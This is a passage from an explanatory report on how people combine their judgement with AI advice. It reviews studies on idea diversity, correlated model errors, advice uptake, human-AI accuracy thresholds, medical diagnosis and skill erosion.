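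*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed five experiments by Lee and Chung. People in those experiments were randomly assigned to do creative tasks, such as thinking of a gift or finding a new use for a household object, with or without ChatGPT. Each participant submitted one idea, and outside judges rated the ideas made with ChatGPT as more original and useful. The reanalysis used software to measure how similar the ideas were in meaning. Ideas made with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, an article from the researchers' university.

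In a task that asked for a toy made from a brick and a fan, only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas from people without it. *New in Nature*, a notice from the Mack Institute, where Meincke and Terwiesch work, adds that nine participants independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". This example is extreme. In one of the five experiments, diversity did not clearly fall, and the researchers suspect that the task left little room for variety.

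Some of the sameness arose because participants typed similar requests, and models return similar ideas to similar requests. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were also old. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's, but still far less varied than people's. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI at work, concludes that across fields, AI raises individual creative performance but reduces collective diversity.

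More recent systems do not always converge, at least when they analyse data. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two AI agents that write and run their own code, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent made 20 attempts, using the same survey data from which 73 teams of researchers had already answered the question. Codex varied its methods about as much as human teams did. Claude Code ran 1,058 statistical models in its 20 attempts, compared with 342 for a random sample of 20 human teams.

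This is good evidence against the claim that an AI has only one way of doing things. But a group benefits when its members make different errors, and different methods don't guarantee that. Both agents' estimates were broadly in line with the human ones, except on a scale that combined several survey questions, where both departed from the human teams in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that both agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions than people did. If this was a mistake, two products from rival companies may have shared it even though each used varied methods.

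### Asking several AIs

People who worry about relying on one AI might consult several. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested the effect of doing so with 348 crowd workers in Japan. Depending on their group, participants used 50 short profiles to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave an answer, read advice and reasons from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a small statistical model that was right on exactly 35 of the 50 profiles (70%). Without advice, participants were right about 64% of the time.

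Participants predicted more accurately with three advisers than with one for income (about 74% correct against 71%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not clearly so for reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. If five independent advisers were each right 70% of the time, their majority would be right 84% of the time, so participants missed most of the gain that an independent panel could have given them. But the researchers had trained all of these advisers on the same 500 profiles, so they weren't independent.

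The panels also changed how people treated their own correct answers. The next table gives the average uptake of advice in the groups with three AIs, both when the AIs agreed and when they didn't. When the AIs split two to one, "advice" means the majority's answer.

| Task | AIs | Uptake of right advice (%) | Uptake of wrong advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90 | 79 |
| Income | Split | 46 | 40 |
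| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54 | 58 |
| Reoffending | Split | 31 | 25 |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59 | 68 |
| Dating | Split | 37 | 35 |

When all three AIs were wrong, people who had been right abandoned their answer 58% to 79% of the time. When only two were wrong, they did so 25% to 40% of the time. Unanimity made people accept more advice, both right and wrong, without making them better at telling the two apart. These averages are imprecise because a unanimous panel was seldom wrong and each participant saw few such cases.

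Following a unanimous panel was still sensible on the whole. Unanimous panels were more accurate than divided ones, and in the reoffending and dating tasks people became more accurate by deferring to them. Deferring was harmful in the few cases where every adviser had made the same mistake and only the person knew better.

When one AI in a panel of five dissented, people switched to the majority's answer less often. The rate fell from 67% to 38% for reoffending and from 65% to 42% for dating, but the drop for income was too small to be reliable. A three-to-two split lowered people's confidence and did not improve their accuracy.

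Sasahara and colleagues show that people who are unsettled by disagreement among advisers may be misreading it. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. Some disagreement is normal among independent advisers. Agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the advisers are independent. When three independent advisers with 70% accuracy all agree, they are right about 93% of the time, whereas three copies of one adviser always agree and are right 70% of the time. A user cannot tell from the answers to one question whether her advisers are independent or copies.

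### Shared errors that may not have spread

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how independent commercial language models' errors are. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula above, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro compares that correlation with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, at which three people would count as between 1.9 and 2.5.

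The gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two people who answer "50%" to every question have perfectly correlated errors, even if they share no bias, because the same unpredictable events surprise them both. Part of the 0.77 must come from such shared surprises. The human figures are from a 2014 paper, so they concern different questions. A fair comparison would compute both correlations on the same 568 questions.

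Still, the models were often wrong together, and all three overestimated how often events would happen. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites two 2025 studies which found that errors are more correlated among more capable models. If so, switching between suppliers will protect a group less as the models improve, although they will also make fewer errors.

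Whether people absorb these errors matters more for a group, and Spiro found no sign that they had. For 179 questions, he compared the community's forecast just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with its forecast about three months later. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers (correlation 0.20). But they had also moved towards the truth, as forecasts do when news arrives, and the models' answers tended to lie in that direction too. After he allowed for this, the remaining movement towards the models was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.36). The forecasts had not bunched together either.

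This result deserves some weight because it concerns real forecasters who were free to use AI as they liked, whereas most of the evidence for harm comes from experiments that gave people advice. The forecasters also had good reason to ignore the models, because the Metaculus community scored 0.084 on a standard measure of squared error, where lower is better, and the best of the three models scored 0.161.

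But the test was weak, with only a 23% chance, by Spiro's calculation, of detecting an effect of the size he observed. Few people were probably using ChatGPT for serious forecasting by February 2023, and the models whose influence he measured did not exist yet. The community forecast is also a median, so a minority of forecasters copying AI would barely move it. His description of the AI monoculture as "built but not yet activated" goes slightly beyond his data, because "not yet" assumes that it will be activated.

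He also compared the kinds of question on which people and models were too optimistic. For questions resolved before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar (correlation 0.87), though with only five categories this could easily be chance. If the similarity is real, the models learned their biases from human writing. People who consult them would then mostly get their own bias repeated back, and an AI would seldom move a biased group closer to the truth the way the AI answer of 98 did.

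### When convergence does no harm

A group loses nothing by agreeing with an AI that is nearly always right. In the voting example, nine people advised by an AI are right more often than nine unadvised people once the AI's accuracy exceeds about 82%. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the advised group would be right about 99% of the time, compared with 90% for the unadvised group. Larger groups need a more accurate AI to benefit from its advice, and the crowd of 101 would need one that is right more than 99.9% of the time.

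Convergence also does no harm to the decision if nobody pools the judgements. A driver who asks an AI whether an engine noise is serious wants her own answer to be right, and it doesn't matter to her that other drivers got the same one. But informal pooling is common. Second opinions and appeals are examples, and they only work if the second person can disagree with the first. An organisation that relies on them can keep some people from seeing the AI's advice. In the hybrid confirmation tree, for example, a second person who hasn't seen it settles disagreements between the first person and the AI.

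Even without pooling, shared errors can hurt the people being judged. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan raised this worry about "algorithmic monoculture", the use of one algorithm by many institutions. If five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time, independently of one another, all five will reject her about three times in 10,000. If they all follow one model with the same error rate, all five will reject her 20% of the time. Each employer's accuracy is the same in both cases, so none of them has a reason to notice.

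Finally, people can consult different AIs. If each of the nine voters had her own AI, equally accurate but with independent errors, their majority would be right about 98% of the time, compared with 89% when they share one AI and 90% when they have none. The gain would be much smaller if the AIs' errors were correlated. To find out how much smaller, an organisation would have to ask all the AIs the same questions and count how often they are wrong together.

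## When does a person's knowledge improve on the AI's answer?

An organisation can let a person judge a case alone, show her an AI's advice before she decides, or let the AI decide alone. In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener and colleagues worked out which option is most accurate, depending on how accurate she and the AI are and how well she tells right advice from wrong.

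### Two thresholds

The earlier formula for advised accuracy shows that advice helps a person when the AI's odds of being right, divided by her own, exceed *w*/*u*, where *w* is her uptake of wrong advice and *u* is her uptake of right advice. A similar comparison shows when the AI should decide without her. In the 100-case example, only the AI is right on 24 cases and only the person on 14.

An AI that decides alone gains the 24(1 − *u*) cases in which an advised person would have rejected its right advice, but loses the 14(1 − *w*) cases in which she would have rejected its wrong advice. The AI alone is therefore more accurate than the advised person when 24/14 is greater than (1 − *w*)/(1 − *u*).

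If the two make errors independently, 24/14 equals the AI's odds divided by the person's. Writing *R* for this ratio gives both conditions in their general form:

- Advice beats the unaided person when *R* > *w*/*u*.
- The AI alone beats the advised person when *R* > (1 − *w*)/(1 − *u*).

In the example, *R* is about 1.71, *w*/*u* is 0.5 and (1 − *w*)/(1 − *u*) is 1.75. Advice clearly helps her, but she only slightly improves on the AI alone, because removing her would gain 9.6 cases and lose 9.8. If the AI were right on 81 cases instead of 80, it would do better without her.

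If she accepted wrong advice as readily as right advice, both thresholds would equal 1 and the advised person would never be the best choice. She would be mixing her own answers with the AI's at random, and a random mixture can't be more accurate than the better of the two. The more her acceptance rate for right advice exceeds her rate for wrong advice, the wider the range of AI accuracy over which advising her makes sense.

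*R* also varies from case to case. An AI may be far better than people at recognising some photographs and worse at others, so a manager who can estimate *R* for each case can divide the work accordingly.

### Dividing 100 photographs

Fügener and colleagues tried this on the data from their 2019 image-labelling experiment. They looked for the most accurate way to use 100 people on 100 images, based on the fitted lines that predict people's accuracy from the network's certainty.

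The best division left the 64 images the AI was surest about to the AI alone. One person with the AI's advice handled each of the next 16, and a group of four or five people without advice handled each of the 20 images the AI was least sure about. Automating 64 images frees 64 people, which makes the large groups possible. The groups work without advice because, on images like these, it would make them repeat the AI's mistakes.

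The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over having one unaided person label each image. It includes results from six subgroups of the data, because Fügener and colleagues repeated the simulation on each.

| Data | AI labels every image | One advised person per image | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.9 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Low between-task complementarity | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
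| High between-task complementarity | 8.3 | 15.1 | 24.0 |
| Low within-task complementarity | 9.5 | 9.3 | 17.5 |
| High within-task complementarity | 8.3 | 14.3 | 18.6 |
| AI weaker than people | −8.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| AI stronger than people | 25.9 | 21.5 | 25.6 |

A gain of 19.5 points brings accuracy to about 88%. Ten unaided people per image would reach about 86%, according to the fitted lines from the same experiment, so the division is slightly more accurate with a tenth of the labour.

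Fügener and colleagues attribute 16.9 points of this gain to substituting the AI for people on some images, 3.0 to moving the freed people to harder images, and −0.4 to giving people the AI's advice. Substitution adds more than automating every image (16.9 points against 8.9) because the AI takes over only the images on which it is likely to beat a person.

In two of the subgroups, letting the AI label everything was slightly more accurate than the "best" division of images between people and the AI. People have little to add when they struggle with the same images as the AI or when the AI is much better than they are. The division still gave them some images because it relied on rough predictions.

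These results depend on several assumptions. The network's certainty must be a good guide to its accuracy, or the rule will send the wrong images to people. People must be able to move between images without penalty. They must also behave as they did in the experiment, where everyone labelled all 100 images, although someone who receives only the hard ones may work more carefully or become discouraged. The fitted lines also came from the same 100 images used to test the division, which probably makes the division look better than it is.

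Fügener and colleagues repeated the exercise with the participants who had seen how certain the network was, and the division of images hardly changed, with 61 going to the AI, 21 to single advised people and 18 to groups.

The division also assumes that people have nothing to do except label photographs. A person can know something the AI doesn't and still be more useful in another job. Fügener and colleagues considered the case where freed people can do other useful work. Suppose that people's accuracy closely follows the AI's, so that they are right on 34% of the cases where the AI is right on 30%. If freeing a person is worth as much as a tenth of a correct answer, the AI should take even those cases from unaided people, because its 30% plus the 10% gained elsewhere is more than 34%.

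### What the experiments show on average

Few organisations divide work this way. In most experiments, as in most offices, a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

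People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which people and AI had these accuracies:

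| Task | People alone (%) | AI alone (%) | People with AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That may well be true, but part of the pattern can be explained without it. *R* is about 2.2 for the hotel reviews and 0.63 for the birds. Somebody who accepted 60% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice on both tasks would have thresholds of 0.5 and 1.75. She would do worse than the AI on the reviews, where *R* is above both thresholds, and better than it on the birds, where *R* lies between them.

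If errors were independent, these habits would give 70% accuracy on the reviews, close to the actual 69%, but only 83% on the birds, well short of the actual 90%. So the bird-watchers probably did judge the advice better, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest.

Most of the AI in that review was not generative, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the review's studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect. Language models can discuss a case and explain their answers, so it was reasonable to hope that they would work better with people.

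So far, people and AI together have not, on average, outperformed the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of which were not in the earlier review. As in that review, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrinks to *g* = −0.20.

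Only 54 experiments allow a comparison with the better of the person and the AI working alone, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues report that a second AI, from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the decisions to keep a paper based on its abstract and 83% of the later decisions to include it. It found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it re-examined. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked samples of 30 papers themselves, and call for larger independent audits. The new review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its experiments must have used models well behind the best ones now available.

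Results were better in experiments where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned sub-tasks in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and with better results relative to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (p = 0.031). These results fit the photograph simulation, but Vaccaro and colleagues made many such comparisons without adjusting for how many they made, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

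#### Medicine and prediction

There is still little evidence on doctors working with language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed ones that met their criteria. Two measured the accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation. Together they suggest that accuracy was 1.59 times as high with a model, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so accuracy with a model could be much lower or much higher than without one.

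In two more studies, which scored diagnosis and patient management together, the model added 4.9 points (0.7 to 9.1), but Wang and colleagues calculate that the effect in a new setting could range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Models improved the quality of documentation, but about 26% to 36% of it contained factual errors. In studies that also tested the model by itself, doctors using the model did not always outperform the model alone.

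*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 25 language models and 73 senior researchers and doctoral scholars predicted which features of an academic paper would go with a discussion of racial or gender inequality. The scoring scale ran from −1 to 1, with zero for guessing.

On the simpler predictions about race, the average person and the average model scored almost the same (0.411 and 0.416). Pooling raised the people's score to 0.584 and the models' to 0.475. The people still scored higher when Li and colleagues compared crowds of equal size. But on predictions about pairs of features, the average model scored 0.400 and the average person only 0.128, and pooling did not reliably close the gap.

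Even if individual people are no better than a model, their errors can therefore cancel more completely when their answers are combined. This comparison was between crowds of people and crowds of models, so it doesn't show how well a mixed crowd would do, but it is a reason to test one.

### Seven studies of doctors

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice and again afterwards. This makes their data better for studying why a combination of person and AI fails, which averages across hundreds of papers cannot show.

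Campagner and colleagues proved that a person advised by an AI does better than either would alone if she is right more often than the AI in the cases where she overrides it, and if her switches to the AI's answer correct more mistakes than they create. In the 100-case example, she overrides the AI rightly 9.8 times and wrongly 9.6 times, and switches rightly 14.4 times and wrongly 4.2 times. These are the same comparisons as in the two thresholds, but this result doesn't require independent errors. It does assume that she keeps any answer she and the AI agree on, or at least that changing such answers does no net harm.

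The uptake figures below follow from the counts that Campagner and colleagues published.

| Study | AI system | Doctors alone (%) | AI alone (%) | Doctors advised (%) | Uptake of right advice (%) | Uptake of wrong advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | Simulated | 76 | 80 | 77 | 16 | 9 |
| Heart traces | Simulated | 59 | 70 | 66 | 41 | 14 |
| Risk of bowel bleeding | Simulated | 73 | 83 | 78 | 37 | 15 |
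| Bowel inflammation | Simulated | 78 | 81 | 80 | 34 | 15 |
| Severity of colitis | Simulated | 83 | 80 | 84 | 34 | 22 |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79 | 78 | 88 | 81 | 10 |
| Bowel growths | Real | 77 | 73 | 80 | 77 | 36 |

In the last three studies, where doctors had been more accurate than the AI to begin with, doctors advised by the AI did better than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate to begin with, and the advised doctors did worse than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

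Their own counts suggest instead that the combination failed in the four studies because doctors rejected 59% to 84% of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes. The doctors lost little unique knowledge, since they kept 85% to 91% of the correct diagnoses that the AI contradicted. The endoscopists who diagnosed bowel growths gave up far more of these diagnoses (36%), but with the AI's help they still beat the AI alone by about seven points because they accepted most of its correct advice.

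Keeping unique human knowledge is not enough to make a person useful. The doctors who looked at knee scans protected their knowledge better than any other group, but with the AI they were one point more accurate than on their own and three points less accurate than the AI alone.

In both studies with real AI systems, doctors took up correct advice much more often than in the five with simulated ones. They may have found the real tools more convincing. With only seven studies, and only 12 images in the spinal one, the difference could also be due to chance.

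### When the person has information the AI lacks

So far, people and AI have mostly looked at the same photograph, scan or review. A person who has information the AI lacks should find it easier to improve on its answer, even when the AI is stronger.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the probability that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history contained the referring doctor's reasons for the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had learned from about 250,000 X-rays and did not have the clinical history.

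*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) describes one of the experiment's three versions, in which 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. In another version, each radiologist read every case in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, so Agarwal and colleagues could see how the AI changed one person's judgement of the same patient.

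The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and the radiologists moved their estimates towards its predictions. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. They also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

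"Improved" here means closer to the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results when they defined this standard in other ways.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

They attribute the disappointing result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

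A hypothetical case shows how the second mistake can destroy unique knowledge. Suppose that, before anyone examines a patient, the odds of a disease are even. A shadow on the X-ray triples those odds, but the clinical history divides them by five. The correct odds of disease are therefore 3 to 5, a probability of 37.5%, and the radiologist rightly concludes that the patient is probably healthy.

The AI now reports odds of 3 to 1 in favour of disease, based on the same shadow. The report adds no new information, so her estimate shouldn't change. If she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies her odds by three and gets 9 to 5, or 64%. She then diagnoses the disease because she has counted the shadow twice and the history only once.

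Underweighting the AI's report doesn't necessarily prevent her mistake. If she gives it half its proper weight, she multiplies her odds by the square root of three instead of by three and arrives at about 51%, which is still enough to change her diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone could only reduce the benefit of advice. For advice to make a diagnosis worse, as it sometimes did in their experiment, people must also misjudge how much the two sources overlap.

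*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports that people gave too little weight to AI predictions, both in its own experiment and in these radiology data.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should diagnose each patient, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. They concluded that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its prediction. The radiologists did have extra knowledge, but showing them the prediction was a poor way to use that knowledge because they didn't combine the two correctly. If they did, many more patients would be best diagnosed by a radiologist who had seen the prediction.

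#### One weight for every case

People may also fail to notice when their extra information matters. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong propose that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, even when they have information the algorithm lacks.

For example, a shop manager might have a forecasting program that predicts 100 sales a day. On an ordinary Tuesday she has no extra information but guesses 120, so she splits the difference and orders 110, although the program was right. The next week a rival shop closes, and she correctly expects 160 sales. She splits the difference again, orders 130 and runs out. She gives her own estimate half the weight both times, which is too much on the ordinary day and too little when the rival closes. Telling her to trust herself more would improve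 the second order but make the first one worse.

Asking her a narrower question could help with both. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking only how much their private information should change the algorithm's forecast. In the shop, she would be asked only how many extra sales the closure will bring. On an ordinary day she would answer none, so her gut feeling would not affect the order.

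In the paper's models, the adjustment gives better forecasts because people make random errors when they process information that the algorithm already has. For a forecaster who makes no such errors, the two questions work equally well. The advantage shrinks when people also make random errors with their private information, since those errors enter the forecast either way. Experiments with students and online workers supported the models' predictions. The method requires people to know which of their information is private, and a radiologist, for example, cannot easily say how much of her opinion came from the shadow.

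#### Testing for knowledge nobody can name

An employer may not know whether its staff have any such information, but past decisions can sometimes reveal it. Alur and colleagues have proposed a formal test, which finds pairs of cases that look identical in the AI's data but that the person judged differently, and checks whether the person's judgements correlated with the outcomes.

Suppose a hospital finds 100 pairs of patients with the same recorded symptoms and test results. In each pair, the same doctor had judged one patient to be in more danger, and only one of the two later deteriorated. If her judgments were no better than chance, she would have picked the right patient in about 50 pairs. If she picked the right one in 65, she was probably responding to something that isn't in the data, because the chance of getting 65 or more right by luck is about two in a thousand.

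This can reveal unique human knowledge even in a doctor who is less accurate than the AI overall, and it doesn't require her to explain what she noticed. But exact pairs are rare when records are detailed, and if the pairs are only approximate, she may just have noticed a recorded difference that the matching ignored. Her judgement may also affect the outcome, for instance if the patients she worries about receive better care.

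### Do people now make strong systems worse?

Some researchers conclude from this evidence that people add value to weaker systems and subtract it from stronger ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) states this rule, relying on the 2024 review. If the rule holds, people will subtract value from more and more decisions as AI improves.

The thresholds give this view some mathematical support. Suppose the AI in the 100-case example improves from 80% to 95% while the person stays at 70%. She alone is now right in only 3.5 cases, and the AI alone is right in 28.5. If she still rejects 70% of wrong advice, she must accept more than 91% of right advice to avoid doing worse than the AI alone. None of the seven groups of doctors accepted more than 81%.

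Others hold that a less accurate judge can still improve a more accurate one's decisions, and the photograph experiment is a clear example. Participants without advice were less accurate than the network, but those with advice were slightly more accurate than it. Campagner and colleagues' proof also doesn't require the person to be more accurate than the AI, only to be right more often than not when she overrides it.

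A person can improve on the AI's answers if her errors differ from the AI's and she is more confident when she is more likely to be right. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, whether or not the person is sure of her own answer, and she is right 70% of the time. She is sure in one case in five, and right in 98% of those. If the organisation follows her when she is sure and the AI otherwise, it will be right in 91.6% of cases.

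Both conditions are necessary. If her confidence were unrelated to her accuracy, and she were right on only 70% of the cases she was sure about, the same rule would lower accuracy to 86%. If the AI were also right on 98% of the cases she was sure about, her help would add nothing. The gain also disappears once the AI is right 98% of the time on every kind of case, however well she knows when she is right.

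The radiology experiment offers some evidence that experts' confidence is useful in this way, since advice harmed the radiologists who were confident and helped those who were unsure. The AI's own confidence matters too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this as the chance that an AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. For each increase of ten percentage points in that chance, people's accuracy with the AI rose by about two points relative to that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

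This need not conflict with the photograph experiment, where showing people the network's certainty barely changed their accuracy. That experiment varied whether people saw the certainty, while *Beyond Accuracy* varied how informative it was.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The reviews describe what usually happens when a person sees advice and then makes the final decision, as in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review. The pessimists have the better evidence on that question, and the 2026 review strengthens their case. But a poor average result for advised people doesn't show that they know nothing useful. In the photograph simulation, people added about ten points to what the network could do alone, mostly by working without its advice on the images that were hard for it.

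A particular organisation can settle the dispute for itself by finding out whether its people's overrides are right more often than wrong, but this takes a lot of data. If 55% of overrides were right, it would need to check about 780 of them to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from 50%. In the study of bowel inflammation, doctors overrode the AI in 686 cases where one of the two was right, and the doctors were right in 49% of them. Even with that many cases, the result is too close to 50% to tell with confidence whether the overrides helped or harmed.

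## Do skills fade, or never form, after long use of AI?

The most accurate division of the 100 photographs in the previous section gave the AI the images it was most confident about and left people the hardest ones. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a problem with such arrangements in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when something unusual happens. Bainbridge wrote that the operator's contribution may become "more crucial" as automation advances. But people become good at running a process by running it, and an automated plant gives them few chances. The operator therefore meets the rare hard cases with less practice than earlier operators had.

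*On being a human in the loop*, by eight2late, recounts how the engineer Mica Endsley has extended the argument to AI. She expects people to become less able to make up for an AI's shortcomings as the AI becomes more capable.

Whether skills fade depends largely on whether easy cases keep people good at hard ones. Someone who used to judge 100 cases a week and now gets only the hardest 20 still sees as many hard cases as before. But if she learned from the other 80 what a normal case looks like, she will slowly get worse at noticing abnormal ones. If she learned nothing from them, losing them spares her some tedious work without making her less skilled.

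### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. AI software can draw a box around anything in the video that looks like a polyp, a growth that may become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software, and included only the examinations that doctors performed without it.

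According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to *Is AI ruining our skills?* in Scientific American.

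Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods without random assignment, so something other than the doctors may have changed. The centres had the software only on some days. If patients who came on days without it were less likely to have adenomas than the earlier patients, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after adjusting for other factors, but no adjustment can account for differences that nobody recorded. Each doctor performed only about 34 of the later examinations on average, too few to tell whose detection had declined.

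A Norwegian trial followed one group of doctors for longer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Mori was also a co-author of the Polish study.) The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. From the first phase to the last, the rate fell for three of them and rose for the other three.

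The two results are compatible, although this looks like a failure to replicate. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors extends to a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish estimate. The AI also did not help these doctors while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been averse to using it, and report that some found its sound signal disturbing. If these doctors paid little attention to the AI, it is unlikely to have reduced their skill.

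Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The team suggests that the decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI.

"Deskilling" may be the wrong word if doctors who are used to AI become less attentive without it, rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that clinicians who use AI continuously become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on. A doctor who carries that habit over to an examination without AI could miss more adenomas while still knowing what an adenoma looks like. The harm to the patient is the same, but a hospital might correct a lapse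 of attention in days, whereas lost skill would take retraining.

Unlike the Polish study, a longer one by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady over the three years after their hospital introduced AI, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve with three more years of experience anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

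### Seven years of accounting software

Forgetting is easier to recognise in the case of AccComp, the pseudonym of an accounting firm studied in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). In 2008 the firm, which has nearly 1,000 employees, introduced software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and cars. The software calculated how much value each asset had lost and prepared the tax reports. This work had been slow because national tax rules and ordinary accounting practice treat loss of value differently. The software was not AI in the modern sense, but it took over a task that needed expert judgement.

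The program worked so well that the accountants stopped paying attention. The tax office sent fewer and fewer queries because the reports no longer contained errors. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. They also lost interest in training on changes to the law and began sending off reports unchecked, although they were legally responsible for them. In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that lacked these functions. The accountants then had to do the work in Excel and found they no longer knew how to do it.

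"Sue", who had been with the firm for years before the program arrived, had known how to do the task but now felt unsure of it. "Amy" and "Mary", in the same office, had joined at around the time the program arrived. They could handle standard cases but had never learned the finer points, because the program dealt with those. Sue needed to recover a skill that Amy and Mary still needed to acquire. A manager who looked only at the reports they produced between 2008 and 2015 would have seen no difference among the three.

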